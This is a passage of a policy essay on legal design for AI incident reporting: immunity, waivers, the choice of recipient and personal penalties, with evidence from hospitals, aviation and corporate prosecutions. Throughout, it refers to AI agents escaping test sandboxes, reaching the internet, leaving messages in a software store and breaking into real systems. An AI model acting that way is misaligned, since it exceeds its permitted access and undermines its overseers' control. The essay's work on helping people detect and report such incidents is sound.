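A safe harbour is a rule that shields people or companies from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an early case for reporting by AI developers, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers share safety-critical information with governments, other developers and independent experts. They recognised that developers would hesitate if the information could be used against them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test their models in good faith. Neither paper focuses on engineers who report their own mistakes.

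Later proposals have also focused on companies. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors. To keep the shield, a developer would have to publish documentation about its model and update it within 30 days of discovering a new way the model fails. The bill at least ties protection to prompt disclosure, unlike the Illinois liability shield backed by OpenAI. But 30 days is slow, and the shield would not protect an engineer whose employer wants to blame them for an incident.

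California, New York and Illinois could add use immunity to their incident-reporting laws by borrowing wording from a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. That law bars the use of required reports as evidence in court and restricts regulators from punishing a company based on information they obtained only through its report. Authorities can still build a case from other evidence, as they can under the oil-spill rule's use immunity.

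Who receives the reports may matter more than how the immunity is worded. In California and Illinois, developers' reports can reach the attorney general, which looks more like the FAA's 1975 programme than NASA's 1976 one. A body that studies AI but cannot fine anyone, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would be a closer match for NASA.

Even with the right recipient, a reporting system for AI developers could not simply copy NASA's. Removing names works in aviation because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. Only a few companies build frontier models, and perhaps five people at one of them would know about a particular escape. Even with every name deleted, a report about agents leaving messages in a software store would point to OpenAI and to the people on call that week. Removing the company's name, as NASA does, would also defeat the purpose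 of an early report, because somebody has to know which test to stop. The system should therefore hide the engineer's name but not the developer's, and its designers should assume that colleagues will sometimes guess who reported.

Rivalry also makes developers reluctant to share. Airlines compete too, but they fly many of the same aircraft, and any crash can put passengers off flying. An AI developer that admits to an escape may reveal what its unreleased model can do and lose customers to a competitor. Yet the 1974 crash happened partly because one airline had warned only its own crews. Anthropic and Meta have also had models break into real systems during testing, so a warning from one developer about how its agents escaped could help the others. A neutral recipient could leave out details of the model and pass on the method of escape without naming the developer, much as NASA does in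 its alerts.

The largest difference from aviation is that AI engineers have no licence to lose. The FAA can offer pilots something valuable because it can suspend their licences. A regulator's promise not to punish AI engineers would do little for them, because the power to punish them lies with their managers. The rail agreements and the European rule on employers are therefore better models than NASA's waiver. A developer could promise in its employment contracts not to punish staff for incidents they report, and extend that promise to unvested shares and to contractors. A law could require it to do so.

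The ten-day limit is also too long. Ten days from the alert of 27 June would have ended on 7 July, when OpenAI was restarting its tests, four days before the break-in. NASA's system mostly collects lessons from events that are already over, whereas an escaped agent may still be active when an engineer notices it. A limit of 24 hours from the first suspicion would suit such incidents better, with protection for reports that turn out to be wrong.

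Excluding accidents would also cause problems. A pilot normally knows whether the aircraft has crashed, but an engineer who finds that an agent has reached the internet may not know for weeks whether it has harmed anyone. If the waiver lapsed whenever harm came to light, nobody could rely on it when reporting. A better rule would base protection on what the engineer knew when sending the report, and withhold it from anyone who had caused the harm deliberately or tried to hide it.

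## When legal protection is not enough: evidence from hospitals

Waiving sanctions increases reporting only where fear of punishment was keeping people quiet. Hospitals are the best place to test whether fear was the obstacle, because many changed their liability rules and researchers tracked the results. The US and Denmark both gave hospital reports legal protection about twenty years ago, and a large share of incidents in both countries still goes unreported.

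### Events that staff did not think they had to report

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the records of patients discharged in October 2008 under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. The office identified patients harmed by their care, then asked the hospitals for their own reports on those events. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured 14% of the events. Staff had not considered another 61% reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time.

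Fear is most plausible as an explanation for the 25%. It may also account for some of the 61%, because hospital administrators did the classifying, and "we did not think it counted" is an easy answer to give an inspector.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) repeated the exercise for October 2018 and found that this time hospitals had missed 49% of the events. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the second study also counted events as captured if hospitals had found them through other kinds of surveillance. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff said that 46% of the missed events were known complications or side effects, 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's illness, and 16% fell outside the hospital's own criteria, which at several hospitals covered only death or serious injury.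 Staff conceded that they should have captured 8%.

A waiver or a penalty for silence would have done little to get most of these events reported. An AI developer has the same problem if its engineers treat sandbox escapes as routine repair work, and a clear list of reportable events would help it more than giving staff immunity.

Hospitals also reported few of the events they captured to outside authorities. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events in the sample, and they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. This suggests that a good internal report does not guarantee disclosure, though the numbers are small.

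### Protected reports in the US and Denmark

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 was meant to reassure US hospitals that their reports would not end up in court. A hospital can contract with a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects and analyses reports from its members. Lawyers for an injured patient generally cannot obtain what the hospital writes for that organisation, though they can get the medical records. The Act also bars hospitals from retaliating against staff for reporting in good faith. It does not stop a hospital from disciplining a nurse for the mistake itself, so it is closer to use immunity than to a waiver of sanction.

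By 2019 more than half of acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of them found it valuable, according to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025). Congress also wanted a national pool of reports, but in 2022 only 3 of the 44 organisations working with hospitals sent any data to it. The pool received about 200,000 reports that year, while a single organisation told inspectors it collected 500,000 a year.

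Some hospitals do not trust the protection because state courts disagree about which documents it covers. Some also fear that the health department will punish them for events they share, although a contractor removes identifying details before the department sees anything. Two other causes would remain even if immunity were stronger. Many organisations would have to convert their data into a federal format, and the analysis they get back is too general to be of much use. The inspectors interviewed only five organisations, four hospitals, and some outside experts, so we cannot tell from their findings which cause matters more.

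Experts at one patient advocacy group raised a different problem, alleging that some hospitals send event reports to these organisations to keep the information from patients. Anyone drafting legal protection for AI incident reports should expect some developers to try to shield inconvenient documents in the same way.

Denmark's law, in force since January 2004, went further by requiring staff to report, requiring hospital owners to act on the reports, and forbidding anyone to punish staff for reporting. Danish patients can also claim compensation without proving anyone was at fault, so doctors there already had less reason than American doctors to fear a lawsuit. Staff filed 5,740 reports in the first year.

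An evaluation of the first two years, summarised by the British charity The Health Foundation, found that doctors reported 85% of the adverse events they were involved in and nurses 89%. Fear of sanctions stopped very few of them from reporting. Yet *Learning and feedback from the Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites an estimate that only 4% of incidents reached the national database.

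These figures seem to measure different things, so they conflict less than they might. The high ones appear to come from clinicians' own accounts, which cover only events they noticed and probably overstate how often they reported them. The 4% is a share of all events, noticed or not. If both are roughly right, Denmark largely removed the fear but still received reports of only a small share of events.

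It is also unclear whether the reports made patients safer. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010), in *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, found no evidence that they had, despite the substantial resources spent. In 2024 the government considered scrapping the system to save money. The system and its database survived after what the Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Årsberetning 2024* (2025) calls a massive fight.

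### Telling the people who were harmed

Thirty-nine US states have apology laws, which keep a doctor's apology out of court. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested this in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, using an insurer's data on claims from 2004 to 2011 against 90% of US doctors in one undisclosed specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. Doctors who did not operate faced more lawsuits, and the average payment rose.

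This is probably because surgical patients already know things can go wrong, while other patients may learn of an error only from the apology. Those patients cannot use the apology in court, but it gives them a reason to look for other evidence. Use immunity for AI incident reports has the same limit.

By contrast, an earlier study by Ho and Liu found payments 13% lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. Their data covered only cases that ended in a payment, so it left out patients who sued and got nothing. Neither study measured whether doctors reported more errors to their hospitals.

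From July 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals investigated each claim. If they found an error, they admitted it and offered compensation. If they found none, they explained why and defended the case. This went much further than changing the rules of evidence. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) analysed 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007.

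| Measure | Before the programme | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per month, per 100,000 patient visits and discharges | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim (after initial implementation) | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average monthly liability cost per $1,000 of revenue | $18.91 | $7.78 |

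The study had no control group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not have caused all of the decline. Still, the hospitals admitted their errors and did not face the surge in lawsuits that many had feared.

Incident reports from the hospitals' staff and others rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year, the last before the programme, to 15,650 in 2008. Openness with patients evidently did not deter staff from reporting. It is harder to say whether it encouraged them, because reports had already quadrupled from 636 in the five years before 2001, and the hospitals were also working on patient safety in other ways.

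Michigan also gave individuals a protection that the apology laws do not. The hospitals generally settled in their own name and through their own insurance company, so a settlement rarely put a doctor's name in the national database of malpractice payments. An AI developer could similarly tell the victim what happened and pay for the damage without making the engineer a party to the settlement.

Later results are encouraging but uneven. *Medical error disclosure program cuts costs, claims*, in Medical Economics, describes a study of gastroenterology patients in which claims fell from about 16 to 7 per 100,000 visits, but that study also took place at Michigan and involved only 66 claims. Bruce Lambert and colleagues reported in 2016 that a similar programme at the University of Illinois's hospital in Chicago nearly doubled incident reports and halved claims. A 2018 study compared four Massachusetts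 hospitals with similar institutions and found that the trend in new claims improved at some of the four and worsened at none.

### Two prosecutions

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught promptly reported the error, as her hospital required, and the hospital dismissed her eight days later. The hospital did not tell regulators, who learned of the error from an anonymous tip. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of abuse or neglect of an impaired adult, as *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* recounts. She received three years' probation.

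Many nurses said after the verdict that they would think twice about reporting. There seems to be no count of hospital reports before and after it, so nobody knows how many nurses actually reported less. Nurses already worried before the verdict about being blamed for faults in the system, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022). In 2024, Kentucky responded to these concerns with a law that shields health workers from prosecution for most honest errors.

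The British case concerned Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician. Jack Adcock, aged six, died of sepsis in her care at Leicester Royal Infirmary in 2011, on a day when she was covering for absent colleagues and the hospital's computers had failed. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. In January 2018 the High Court ordered her removal from the medical register, and in August the Court of Appeal reversed that decision.

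Trainee doctors keep written reflections to learn from their mistakes, and many doctors believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's as evidence against her. The organisation that had defended her said that her training portfolio had not been part of the evidence. By then, some doctors were saying that they would write less candidly.

Total reports to England's national incident database kept rising in 2018, but this is only weakly reassuring. Nurses file far more reports than doctors, so doctors could have reported much less without much effect on the total. Neither case provides even the rough before-and-after figures that exist for the Dutch air traffic controllers. Prosecutions may well discourage reporting in hospitals, but the evidence so far is mainly what people said they would do.

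### What clinicians give as their reasons

Hospital staff often mention fear in surveys about incident reporting. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a 2025 review, found that nurses worried about discipline, demotion, job loss, legal action and blame from colleagues. In *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (2024), 60% of trainee surgeons did not think staff felt comfortable speaking up when someone in authority did something unsafe.

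Staff at an English mental health trust named lack of time as the biggest barrier to reporting, according to *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (2025). Maternity staff interviewed for *Beyond the report* (2026) complained of complicated forms and trouble logging in. One midwife had often written recommendations in her reports but could not recall ever getting a reply. *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (2026) describes the same lack of feedback in South African hospitals, where a nurse saw "no point" in reporting without it.

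The reasons staff give for not reporting, and therefore the remedy those reasons suggest, can depend on the form of the question. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (2026) surveyed 232 nurses who had failed to report accidents such as needle injuries. When they rated a list of reasons, 45% gave a high rating to fear of blame or of seeming careless, and 38% gave one to a long or complicated reporting process. When they had to pick one main reason, 32 nurses chose the process, 29 chose fear of blame, and another 29 said they did not know how or where to report.

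These nurses had been exposed themselves, so a malpractice suit was unlikely to be their main worry. Many still feared blame, and 42% gave a high rating to fear for their appraisal, contract or promotion. Staff can still fear their managers even with full legal protection, and designers of such protections should not mistake this for fear of liability.

### Why better wards can record more errors

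Report counts are no more reliable than surveys. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher, expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two hospitals, where investigators looked for errors over six months by checking charts, visiting each unit daily and collecting confidential reports. Recorded errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and units that rated their nurse manager more highly had more of them, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper.

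Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the rates. How investigators learned of each error also supports her conclusion. The correlation with the manager's coaching was 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match) for errors known only from voluntary reports, but for errors that chart reviewers also found it was 0.31, which could easily be chance in so small a sample.

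Eight units are too few to prove much, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate errors made from errors detected. Other research does not always show the same pattern. In the systematic review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute-care hospitals*, four of six studies linked better safety attitudes to fewer medication errors. Good leadership may both reduce errors and increase reporting, so the number of reports could rise or fall.

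Suppose one ward makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first files 16 reports and the second files 8, although the second made twice as many errors. OUH's *Årsrapport for patientsikkerhed 2025* records a 7.2% fall in reports at the Danish hospital in 2025, which could likewise reflect fewer errors or less reporting. An AI developer that pays managers for low incident counts would reward teams like the second ward, which have more incidents but report fewer of them.

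### Fear, futility or workload

A more useful measure is the share of known incidents that staff had reported before anyone else found them. To calculate this share, a developer needs a second way of finding incidents, such as an audit of randomly chosen test logs. The audit must include tests that ran without monitors. The developer can then compare the share across different kinds of incident.

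Suppose an audit finds 100 incidents. If staff reported 60 of the 75 caused by somebody else's mistake (80%) but only 5 of the 25 caused by their own (20%), fear is the likely explanation. If they reported 40% of each, a liability waiver will probably increase reporting less than hoped.

| What holds reports back | Signs in the reports | Signs among staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of liability or blame | People report others' mistakes but not their own; anonymous reports reveal events missing from named ones; reports drop after a dismissal or prosecution | They describe incidents by phone but not in writing, or ask for a lawyer first |
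| Futility | People who once reported often have stopped; teams that get replies report more | They know about the problem, discuss it openly and expect nothing to happen |
| Workload | Reports drop before launches and on busy shifts, whoever was at fault; many arrive late or in batches | They start forms and abandon them, or report readily when someone else does the typing |
| Failure to recognise an incident | Whole categories of event are missing, even when nobody was at fault | They log the event as an ordinary bug and make no attempt to hide it |

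Designers should check the last row first, because it accounted for more of the missing hospital reports than any other. They can distinguish fear of liability from fear of a manager by asking whether staff withhold reports even when the law fully protects them. If they do, the remedy has to come from the employer. Futility is the most likely problem where people have already spoken up and been ignored, like the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring.

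An engineer can put off a report for more than one reason, such as tiredness and fear of blame. Hospitals have often changed several things at once, which makes the causes harder to separate. For example, reports rose at the hospital described in *Effects of a special continuous quality improvement in nursing* (2024), but it had introduced penalty-free reporting together with a team to improve care. A developer could learn more by shortening the form for some teams, promising a second group a reply within a day and giving a third group a written waiver. It could then compare what share of incidents each group reports and how quickly. The result would be rough with few teams and few incidents, but still better evidence than a count of reports or a survey of intentions.

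## Penalising people who fail to report

Waivers and immunity make reporting less risky. Lawmakers can also penalise people who stay silent, and in 2026 both a critic of the AI industry and an investor in it called for personal penalties for executives who do.

### The case for personal penalties

The investor is Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded Nutrafol, a maker of hair-growth supplements, and has put money into Anthropic and xAI. Tsetis (2026) argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that a company fine is just another expense, while executives stand to make billions from the risks they take. Some arithmetic supports him. The FRONTIER Act could have cost OpenAI roughly $53 million for the delay between late May and 21 July. An executive who owned 0.1% of the company would have lost about $53,000 in share value. Postponing a major release to investigate a message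 board could easily cost the same person more.

Tsetis also writes that personal liability for his products kept him awake at night, and that it led him to look for risks that were on no checklist and to make sure problems reached him before anyone could play them down. At an AI developer, executives decide which tests have monitors, how staff raise an alarm and how managers treat the person who raises it. If learning of a problem late can leave executives personally liable, they have a reason to get these decisions right without anyone having to threaten engineers.

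American food and drug law gives executives an unusually strong reason to find out about problems in their companies. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, not that he had taken part in it. Executives gain little from ignorance under this rule. Park was fined $250, so the size of the penalty may matter less than being personally charged.

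The economist Dean Baker argues in an essay for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that AI executives should face prison. He doubts that the current federal government would regulate AI well, and he would rely on state prosecutors and civil suits. Baker compares testing AI without adequate safeguards to drunk driving, which the law punishes because it makes an accident much more likely. If the threat of prison made executives more careful, there would be fewer incidents to report.

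Tsetis describes his own experience and Baker draws an analogy, so neither gives evidence that executives who fear penalties hear bad news sooner. Such executives might instead ask staff to put nothing in writing. The effect depends largely on what they can be penalised for.

### Punishing the incident, the silence or the lie

Tsetis would punish leaders who knowingly release a dangerous system, ignore their safety teams' warnings or hide problems from regulators. A law could group these acts together, but the penalty for each would affect reporting differently.

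The earlier example of the engineer showed that a penalty for causing an incident can discourage early reporting unless it comes with a waiver. The penalty may still be worth having because it can make people more careful.

A penalty for failing to report makes staying silent riskier for staff without punishing those who report honestly. But it can also punish people who did not realise that an event mattered, or who were still trying to work out what had happened.

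A penalty for hiding an incident or lying about it is narrower than one for failing to report. It applies to someone who deletes logs, misleads an investigator or tells a colleague to keep quiet, and few people do these things by accident. It also protects the evidence that other penalties depend on. With a waiver, the same engineer loses 30 by reporting and 40 by staying silent. If deleting the logs halves the chance of discovery to 10%, the loss from staying silent falls to 20, so the engineer deletes them and doesn't report. An extra penalty of more than 100 for the deletion would make reporting the better choice again.

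Baker's own analogy of drunk driving illustrates the problem. A drunk driver who hits someone has a strong reason to drive away, because the police may find no trace of alcohol by the time they catch up. The economists Michael French and Gulcin Gumus found that stricter alcohol limits in US states increased hit-and-run driving in fatal crashes. Lawmakers should still punish drunk driving, but if they raise the penalty for the crash, they have to make fleeing worse for the driver than staying.

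### Gree, Uber and SolarWinds

Three US cases show that personal liability can vary widely for executives who keep bad news from outsiders or are accused by the authorities of doing so.

| Executive | Alleged conduct | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charley Loh and Simon Chu, Gree USA | Waited at least six months to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire | Failure to report, conspiracy to defraud the safety regulator, wire fraud | A jury convicted both on the first two charges in November 2023; a judge gave Loh 40 months in prison and Chu 38 in June 2025 |
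| Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer | Concealed a data breach during a federal investigation | Obstruction of justice, misprision (concealing a felony) | A jury convicted him in October 2022; he received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine in 2023 and lost his appeals |
| Timothy Brown, SolarWinds' security chief | Misled investors about weak security | Civil claims, including securities fraud | A judge threw out most of the case in July 2024; the regulator dropped the rest in November 2025 |

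The Gree case comes closest to punishing delay itself. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies and their directors, officers and agents to report a dangerous defect "immediately". According to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*, Loh and Chu knew by September 2012 that Gree's dehumidifiers could catch fire and that they had to report this, but kept selling them. Recall notices later linked the machines to more than 450 fires. MyNewsLA reported that the jury acquitted both men of wire fraud, so their prison terms do not depend on proof that they cheated anyone out of money.

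Congress passed that act in 1972, so its criminal penalty for failing to report went unused for about half a century. Even in this case, the prison sentences came nearly 13 years after the failure to report. An executive in 2012 could reasonably have thought the chance of prison was near zero. Executives may now think the risk is higher, but there is no evidence yet that companies report defects sooner.

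Uber's case was about concealing a 2016 breach in which hackers took data on 57 million customers and 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating a similar breach from 2014, and Sullivan had testified to it about Uber's security. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), he and his staff paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who find security flaws, and had them sign an agreement that called the theft research. Sullivan then approved statements to the commission that the breach had shown to be wrong. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive found out the truth, dismissed Sullivan and made the breach public.

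Sullivan argued on appeal that he had no personal duty to tell the commission anything. The Ninth Circuit found it enough that Uber had a duty and that Sullivan had deliberately caused the company to break it, so it did not decide whether silence alone would have been a crime for someone without such a duty. The court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to reconsider that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June.

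Security chiefs at AI developers should take this precedent seriously, but it has limits. The obstruction charge depended on an open federal investigation, and the misprision charge depended on a felony by the hackers. If an AI agent breaks into another company and no human intended it to, there may be no felony to conceal. A security chief who covered up such a break-in before any investigation began might therefore escape both charges, even though a report could do the most good in those early weeks.

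Sullivan had also told Uber's previous chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. Tsetis's argument for making executives seek out bad news is much weaker if the person who prepares the cover-up faces trial and the boss who hears about it does not.

The SolarWinds case worried security chiefs for a different reason. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, after hackers had used the company's software to get into thousands of customers' networks. The SEC claimed they had told investors that the company's security was better than it was, and relied partly on what staff had written to each other about its weaknesses. According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, industry leaders feared that this would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments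 and discourage security chiefs from documenting vulnerabilities.

The July 2024 ruling left only a narrow set of fraud claims, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). The SEC then dropped those claims permanently, though its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Brown paid no penalty but spent two years as a defendant. The prospect of a similar lawsuit may be enough to deter an engineer from writing down a weakness.

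### How security chiefs reacted

Security chiefs have noticed these cases. In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), a survey of 650 chief information security officers, 78% said they were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% the year before. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) dates the survey to July and August 2025. The SEC had not yet dropped its case against Brown, so the figure may have fallen since.

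BlackFog's *Personal Liability Concerns Impact 70% of Cybersecurity Leaders* (2024) surveyed 400 security decision-makers in the US and Britain about the trend towards personal liability. About a third called it a no-win situation, in which they would suffer inside the company if they reported failings and face prosecution if they did not. Yet 49% thought the possibility of prosecution would improve accountability and transparency. Both groups may be right, since the threat of prosecution can make a security chief more honest with regulators and also more anxious about the board.

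Boards seem to have responded more with attention than with money. In the BlackFog survey, 41% said the board now took security more seriously, but only 10% said it had provided more funding. Some of the effort prompted by the focus on security chiefs may also be mere box-ticking. A survey of more than 1,800 decision-makers by the technology company Fastly left this unclear (Fortune, 2025).

A survey by another security company comes closer to measuring how often breaches go unreported. Bitdefender (2025) asked more than 1,200 IT and security staff in six countries whether they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they believed the authorities should know. Almost 58% said yes, up by 38% since 2023, which implies that the earlier figure was about 42%. The Sullivan sentence and the charges against Brown both came in 2023, so these cases did not stop the pressure from growing. However,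 most of the respondents work under other countries' laws, and the companies behind all these surveys sell security products or services, so they benefit when security chiefs are worried.

Bitdefender reported that 69% of top executives, including security chiefs, had been told to stay silent, compared with 46% of mid-level managers. People who stay silent are often following orders, so penalising only the security chief would leave out whoever gave the order.

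### Queensland: prison when a miner dies

Queensland, a large coal-mining state in Australia, chose to punish the harm itself. In 2017 its government proposed an offence of industrial manslaughter, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a fine of up to A$10 million for companies, according to Engineering News' *‘Industrial manslaughter’ won’t improve safety compliance*. The law initially excluded mines, but since 1 July 2020 senior officers of mining companies can go to prison if their criminal negligence causes a worker's death.

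In World Coal's *QRC says proposed industrial manslaughter legislation needs improving*, the Queensland Resources Council, which represents mining companies, predicted that fear of prosecution would discourage staff from reporting details of incidents and weaken the habit of learning from them quickly. *Legal privilege & safety*, an article in the trade journal AMSJ, similarly argued that the risk of prosecution in general leads companies to hold back near-miss findings that could be used against them.

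The theory is sound, because a penalty for the death gives people more reason to hide their part in it, but the industry had an obvious interest in defeating the bill. An early case under the law for other workplaces fits the prediction. After a forklift killed a worker at Brisbane Auto Recycling in 2019, the company's directors falsely blamed a fall from a truck. In 2020 the company became the first convicted of industrial manslaughter in Queensland. Employers also lied about deaths before any such law existed, so one case is not enough to establish whether the law discourages honest reporting.

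Official inquiries have found little evidence that the new offence has made people in the mines less willing to speak up. Eight weeks before the offence took effect, a gas explosion at the Grosvenor coal mine severely burned five workers, and the state set up a Board of Inquiry. In the preceding months the mine had reported more than a dozen dangerous methane readings to the regulator, so a lack of reports was not the main problem. But the Board found that some contract workers believed they could lose their jobs for raising safety concerns.

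Bonuses were another obstacle. A later review of coal mine safety heard that some workers do not report incidents because they would lose a bonus, according to the Queensland Council of Unions' *“Culture of fear” called out in mine safety review following worker deaths*. The union has an interest in that finding, but it matches the launch-bonus example, in which a manager stays silent despite a full waiver. More encouragingly, workers said in an official survey that they understood their duty to report near misses, according to Queensland's Commissioner for Resources Safety and Health's *The state of safety reporting culture in Queensland's mining industry*. But workers may understand the duty without carrying it out, and no published comparison of near-miss reports before and after July 2020 isolates the law's effect.

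The drafters also left a gap that AI lawmakers could easily copy. According to the law firm McCullough Robertson, the Board found that the offence covered whoever employed or engaged the worker, but not the company operating the mine. Many miners work for labour-hire firms, and AI developers use contractors too. A penalty that depends on the employment contract might fall on a staffing agency and not on the managers who ran the test.

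### Britain's senior bankers: a name beside each duty

After the 2008 financial crisis, few British bankers faced personal penalties, partly because responsibility was so widely shared that regulators could not prove who had been in charge of what. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area if he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

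The regime also gives senior managers a personal duty to disclose any information that the regulators would reasonably expect to receive, even if nobody asks for it. This broad wording meant the drafters did not have to list every kind of bad news, which avoids some of the problems of SB 53, but managers have to guess what the regulators would expect. Guessing is easier for a banker who talks to regulators every month than for an AI executive whose regulator was set up last year.

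In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which promptly failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that TSB properly checked its supplier's assurances that it was ready. His fine suggests that the regulators are willing to penalise an executive for accepting good news too easily, which is very close to Tsetis's idea.

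The other case concerned Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, who approved a letter to the regulator that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on his holding senior posts in finance and set his fine at about £1.1 million. British rules forbid banks to pay these fines for their staff or to insure against them, so both men, unlike Boeing's directors, had to pay personally.

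The official evidence on whether the regime works is favourable but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but they were answering the body that supervises them. The evaluation did not measure whether problems reached senior managers or regulators any sooner. Penalties have also been so rare that few managers can know anyone who received one.

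Banks complained mostly about the regime's paperwork. In July 2025 the government and the regulators began consulting on reforms meant to halve its administrative burden, mainly by requiring fewer advance approvals and simplifying the annual checks on less senior staff. The proposals kept senior managers personally accountable, and an AI law could start from that. OpenAI would have benefited in June 2026 from a single page showing who decides where monitors run, who receives alerts and who can stop a test, even if no regulator ever used it to fine anyone.

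### Money laundering: too many reports

British law is much harsher on staff who might notice money laundering. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people who work in banks, law firms and other regulated businesses commit a crime if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money and do not report it as soon as practicable. They can also be guilty if they had reasonable grounds for suspicion and missed them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. In one of the few prominent cases, the solicitor Philip Griffiths was jailed for failing to report a suspicious house sale, and in 2006 the Court of Appeal cut his sentence from 15 months to six.

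One feature of the law worth copying is that employees meet their duty by telling a named officer inside the firm, who then decides whether to tell the authorities. A junior bank clerk does not have to interpret the law alone or bypass their managers.

The authorities have received more than 850,000 reports a year in recent years, mostly from banks. In 2019 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, found that many reports were of poor quality, partly because staff feared personal prosecution. Staff were reporting trivial matters to protect themselves from being penalised for failing to report, a practice known as defensive reporting.

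The economist Előd Takáts (2011) models this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, with a bank that sees an imperfect sign of whether a transaction is criminal and a government that sees only whether the bank reported it. The government fines the bank if it later proves that an unreported transaction was criminal, but never for reporting an innocent one. A higher fine therefore leads the bank to report transactions it finds less suspicious. Once the bank reports everything, its reports no longer help the government decide where to look.

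The same logic applies to an engineer who had no part in an event and risks little by reporting it. Suppose a report costs the engineer 2 in time and annoyance, and there is a 20% chance that someone discovers a serious event that went unreported. If p is the chance that the event is serious, the engineer reports when

2 < p × 0.2 × penalty

With a penalty of 200, the engineer reports anything with more than a 5% chance of being serious. A penalty of 1,000 lowers that threshold to 1%.

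Now suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 odd events are serious. A quick look costs the engineer 1 and sorts events correctly 90% of the time. After the look, 180 events seem alarming, of which 90 are serious, and 820 seem harmless, of which 10 are serious. An event that seems alarming has a 50% chance of being serious, and one that seems harmless has about a 1.2% chance. The safety team that receives the reports has time to investigate 180 events.

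| Penalty for missing a serious event | What the engineer does | Reports | Serious events the safety team finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Does not look, and reports nothing | 0 | 18, by checking events at random |
| 200 | Looks, and reports the alarming events | 180 | 90 |
| 1,000 | Looks, and reports everything | 1,000 | 18, because it cannot tell which reports matter |

With these numbers, any penalty between about 76 and 820 works. Below that range engineers don't bother to look, and above it they report every event, so the harshest penalty is no more useful to the safety team than the weakest. The right range depends on the chance of discovery. If audits raised that chance from 20% to 50%, a penalty of 80 would have the same effect as one of 200 at the lower chance, and engineers would report everything once the penalty passed about 330.

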